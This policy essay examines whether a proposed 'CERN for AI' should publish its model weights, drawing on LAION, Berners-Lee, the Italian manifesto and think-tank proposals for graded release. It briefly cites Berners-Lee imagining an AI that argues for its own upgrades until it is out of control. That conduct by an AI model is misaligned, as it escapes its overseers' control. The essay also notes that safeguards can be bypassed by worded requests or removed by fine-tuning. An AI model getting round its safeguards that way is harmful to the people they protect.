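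Even a full release would be weak evidence about what a CERN for AI should do with a general-purpose model. A model that recognises particle tracks has few obvious harmful uses, so CERN could publish it without having to weigh the risk of misuse that divides people over releasing more capable systems.

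## The argument for releasing AI models openly (2023–2026)

Since 2023 several campaigns have called for a CERN for AI, and some want it to give away general-purpose models. Most cite CERN's size, independence or steady funding, and they rarely use its openness to argue for giving models away. Tim Berners-Lee does base his argument on the Web, but he does not ask a new laboratory to publish its model weights.

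### What advocates take from CERN

On 29 March 2023, LAION, a German association known for a dataset used to train image generators, made the most direct call for an open laboratory. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 accelerators, specialised chips for training AI models. Researchers everywhere could use it to work on models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time. The models would be open source, and researchers could study the training data.

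LAION used CERN only as a measure of ambition, calling for a facility "analogous to the CERN project in scale and impact". The text mentions neither the Web nor the Convention. LAION argued for openness because universities, governments and whole countries were coming to depend on a few companies. It said open models would let a small firm adapt a model to its own needs and keep control of the weights and data. Schuhmann and colleagues also rejected a recent proposal to slow AI research, arguing that companies and states would then carry on "in the dark".

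As a precaution, they proposed doing high-risk work in safety laboratories with defined security levels, like those in biology. The safety findings would be public, but the petition leaves open whether the centre would publish a model that those laboratories judged dangerous. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures and lists the petition as failed. One comment there, signed by Thomas Dietterich of Oregon, accepted the need for such a computing centre but complained that the petition oversold large language models.

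In his 2025 Guardian article *Why I gave the world wide web away for free*, Berners-Lee found it hard to imagine a big technology company sharing the Web for no commercial reward, as CERN had let him do. He concluded that the world needs "a Cern-like not-for-profit body driving forward international AI research". His argument concerns which kind of institution would be willing to give an invention away, and he did not specify what the new body should give away.

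In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, Berners-Lee also asks for a CERN-like institution for AI safety, where leading researchers would build guardrails together. He imagines an AI that runs a company and argues for upgrades to itself until it is out of control, and he concludes that AI "must be contained", but nobody can contain a model that thousands of people have downloaded. To hold both views, he would have to treat at least the most capable models differently from the Web, and he doesn't say which models that would include.

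Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they list six attributes that they think made CERN successful: a treaty, independence from industry, a council with scientific and political delegates, stable funding, a single site, and scientists who take their experience home. They do not list open publication. They admire the treaty because it binds governments to a common project for decades.

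In Italy, the campaign centres on Giorgio Parisi, a physicist and Nobel laureate. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve principles for a European research centre. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. The manifesto favours open-source development but doesn't cite CERN as the reason. It promises researchers "freedom to publish", a weaker commitment than CERN's duty to publish.

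Parisi's supporters make the comparison with CERN more openly. The Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, hosted a debate on a CERN-inspired public centre "based on open databases and code", and the universities minister, Anna Maria Bernini, gave her full support. Il Sole 24 Ore, a business newspaper, presented a European "Cern of AI" as a way to make AI a public-interest technology, as the Web was. In June 2026 Parisi spoke at the headquarters of the opposition Democratic Party, which Il Messaggero covered in *Schlein e il Nobel Parisi*, with a headline calling for a European AI to curb the big technology companies. Scientists were still debating the proposal that September, according to Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

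*Perché un’intelligenza artificiale open source è un bene per tutti*, a post on the political blog Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, makes the simplest version of the argument from the Web to open AI. It points to the standards that Berners-Lee released at CERN and concludes that AI innovation should rest on the same openness. It does not address the difference between a standard and a trained model, although much of the argument depends on that difference.

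### The argument in full

None of these advocates combines the Convention, the Web and model weights in a single argument. A complete version would need four premises:

1. Research that the public pays for should yield results that the public can use.
2. CERN's treaty makes this a legal duty, and a CERN for AI should have the same duty.
3. The Web shows that giving results away pays.
4. Model weights are results of this kind.

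Anyone who accepts all four should want a CERN for AI to publish its weights.

### Public money and the cost of training

In a speech that Bocconi University published, Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's Director-General, said that CERN passes its technology to society "completely openly", without patents or exclusive licences, because public funds pay for the laboratory. She gave the Web as her example. But CERN drew up a price list for the Web before giving it away, and the LHC experiments keep their data private for years. Public funding is a good reason to release a result, but CERN's practice allows other reasons to outweigh it or delay the release.

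Cost is one such reason. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied to Berners-Lee that developing the Web had required only a few salaries and the existing internet, while AI "takes a few more resources" (Downes, 2025). *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the institution it proposes would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €13 billion for chips.

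A high cost makes a laboratory harder to fund, but is not in itself a reason to withhold its results. The LHC was expensive, and CERN's papers are free to read. Cost becomes a reason for secrecy when the laboratory has to earn the money back. Juijn and colleagues suggest borrowing jointly or bringing in companies, and they want an institute that can pay for itself through licences and paid access. Such an institute could not afford to give away every model. Advocates of full release therefore need governments to cover the whole cost, as they do at CERN, and to accept that countries which paid nothing will also get the models.

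### The treaty and military use

The Convention binds only CERN, and on a narrow reading its duty to publish covers findings but not software. Founders of a new laboratory could write a broader duty that explicitly covers model weights. They would then have trouble with the ban on military work, which is in the same sentence of the Convention as the duty to publish.

The two provisions support each other at CERN, but they would conflict in an AI laboratory. A general-purpose model can write software and analyse documents for an army as well as for a hospital, so publishing it gives every army a tool that is ready to use. Licences offer little protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

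Such use would not breach a clause worded like CERN's, and a government could sign both clauses without legal difficulty. But it would be harder to tell voters that the laboratory had nothing to do with military needs, as Geneva's voters were told in 1953.

CERN faced a small version of this conflict with the Web. Its draft terms of January 1993 excluded military users. The public-domain release three months later, which is the precedent advocates like best, removed that restriction by letting anyone use the code. There is no sign that CERN considered military use when it made the change.

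### What the Web's success says about models

Juijn and colleagues credit CERN with the Web and value the Web at 2.9% of world output, but that figure comes from a McKinsey study of the whole internet, which is older and much larger than the Web. They also concede that most of the benefits of technologies European researchers helped create, such as the internet, went elsewhere. The Web is therefore good evidence that free release can benefit the world, but an awkward precedent for European governments that want a CERN for AI to catch up with the United States.

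The Web code also became more valuable as more people used it, because each new website that followed the same protocols made every browser more useful. Free code helped everyone follow those protocols. Model weights are closer to a finished capability. Someone who downloads a model can use it at once, and it works no better when other people download it too.

Advocates can reply that a popular open model attracts shared work. Programmers write tools for it, researchers compare results on it, and companies publish adapted versions. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They also found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they inferred the benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

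A closer counterpart to the 1993 release would be a set of free standards for connecting AI systems. In AFP's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), Berners-Lee said AI has nothing like the World Wide Web Consortium, and that its developers miss out on the collaboration such a body would bring. A CERN for AI could take on that role without publishing the weights of its strongest model.

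The Web's openness did not prevent a few companies from dominating it. In his Guardian article, Berners-Lee complained that a handful of large platforms now harvest people's data, and he no longer considers all of the Web free. Free code let anyone build on the Web, including those companies. Something similar could happen with open models, since the firms with the most computers and customers are well placed to profit from them.

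### Whether weights are results

CERN publishes its experiments' findings but has never had to give anyone an accelerator. Model weights have features of both a finding and a machine, because they record what a training run produced and whoever holds them can use them. Michelangelo Mangano's view that the CERN Convention implies sharing tools as well as results would cover weights, but a stricter reader could accept a paper on how the model behaves.

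Other scientists need more than a model's weights to check and repeat the work behind it. *AI, l'affondo di Stanford* (Licata, 2026) reports an argument from Stanford that even open-weight models limit scientific research. Without the training data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or trace what it learned from which text. LAION was consistent on this point, since it asked for access to the data as well. People who mainly want something useful need the weights, but so would someone planning an attack.

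### Misuse and the advocates' replies

A laboratory that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. Özcan and colleagues explain that safeguards inside the model don't solve this, because users can get round them with carefully worded requests or remove them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new data). Fine-tuning is cheap, and even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they do it. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety.

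LAION argued that openness makes AI safer because many researchers can find a model's faults faster than one company can. This argument is persuasive about finding faults but weaker about fixing them. When programmers found a security hole in the Web's software, they could publish a corrected version, and honest users had a reason to install it. Developers can also publish a corrected version of an open model, but a person who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

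Giving approved researchers private access would allow some of the same scrutiny with less risk, but it would also let the laboratory choose its own critics. LAION had good reason to distrust this arrangement after watching companies decide how much outsiders could see.

Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) offers another reply, which is that elected institutions would oversee how the laboratory develops its models, so the models could be both released openly and used responsibly. Such oversight could improve the decision to release a model, but it could do little once the model is running on private computers around the world.

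The advocates' best reply is that open models make users independent of suppliers. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the supplier raises prices, changes the terms or leaves the market. This is possible because a released model cannot be recalled, which also makes a harmful release impossible to undo. No licence can preserve that independence and also make harmful releases reversible, so the underlying disagreement is about how dangerous a given model is.

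Large companies also support open weights. On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter asking Washington not to restrict downloadable models prematurely. Il Foglio's *Italy stands to benefit from open-source AI models* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral among the signatories. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so its support is partly commercial. The backing of these companies also makes it harder to present open release as a revolt against big companies.

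### Graded release

Several proposals are meant to keep most of the openness while avoiding the worst risks. They differ mainly in what the laboratory must show before it decides whether to release a model.

The ninth principle in the English text of the European manifesto gives priority to open-source development "when it does not endanger the public", but the text doesn't define danger or specify who would judge it. An Italian text of the manifesto, Unibo Magazine's *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull’Intelligenza Artificiale*, gives open source the same priority without that condition. It also calls for "open and efficient" models where the English text has only "efficient" ones. Supporters who read different versions may therefore expect different release policies.

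*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory that would at first release its models as open source. Once a model posed too great a risk, for example in hacking or synthetic biology, only qualified companies would get its weights, in return for funding. At the highest level of risk, the laboratory would keep the weights to itself, and customers would send requests to the model on its computers. A board of member governments would approve the safety framework that sets these risk thresholds.

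The income this plan could generate is a weakness, though its designers present it as an advantage. Licences would bring in funding and paid access could yield more than the laboratory's programmes cost, while open models would earn it little. Managers short of money would therefore have a reason to find a model too dangerous to release openly. The governments on the board might share that interest, so the risks would need to be assessed by people whose budgets don't depend on the result.

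In a proposal for the same think tank, dated July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Under this rule, a model whose risks are uncertain would stay closed, whereas the manifesto's wording would probably allow its release. They also want common standards, because one company can now publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

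None of these schemes follows from CERN's example, because the LHC experiments do not assess danger when they delay releasing their data. A dangerous model might become safer to release over time, as defences improve or better models spread, but a laboratory would have to test whether it had, instead of setting a release date in advance.

### What one more open model would add

The risk from a new open model depends on what people can already download. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. By mid-2025, China's DeepSeek had narrowed it, but Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations.

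Özcan and colleagues also report broad agreement that future models will very probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise with anything from creating new pathogens to automating cyberattacks. They warn that without advance testing, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

Keeping weights private would not stop all misuse, because people can also abuse a model that runs on a company's servers. But the company can close an account when it discovers the abuse, while nobody can revoke access to a model that has been downloaded.

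For a CERN for AI, how its model compared with the best open rival would matter more than the general case for or against openness. A model no better than that rival would add little to what attackers or honest users could already do, and its main value would be its published training data, published code and public owner. A model well ahead of every open rival would be far more useful to science and business, but releasing it would also give attackers the same abilities months sooner.

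In 2024 Juijn and colleagues advised that if open models from private companies kept up with the best closed ones, a CERN for AI should focus less on training its own models from scratch and more on making the open ones safer and building on them. They warned that the laboratory would then depend on licence terms set by others, and Meta had already restricted one of its licences in the EU.
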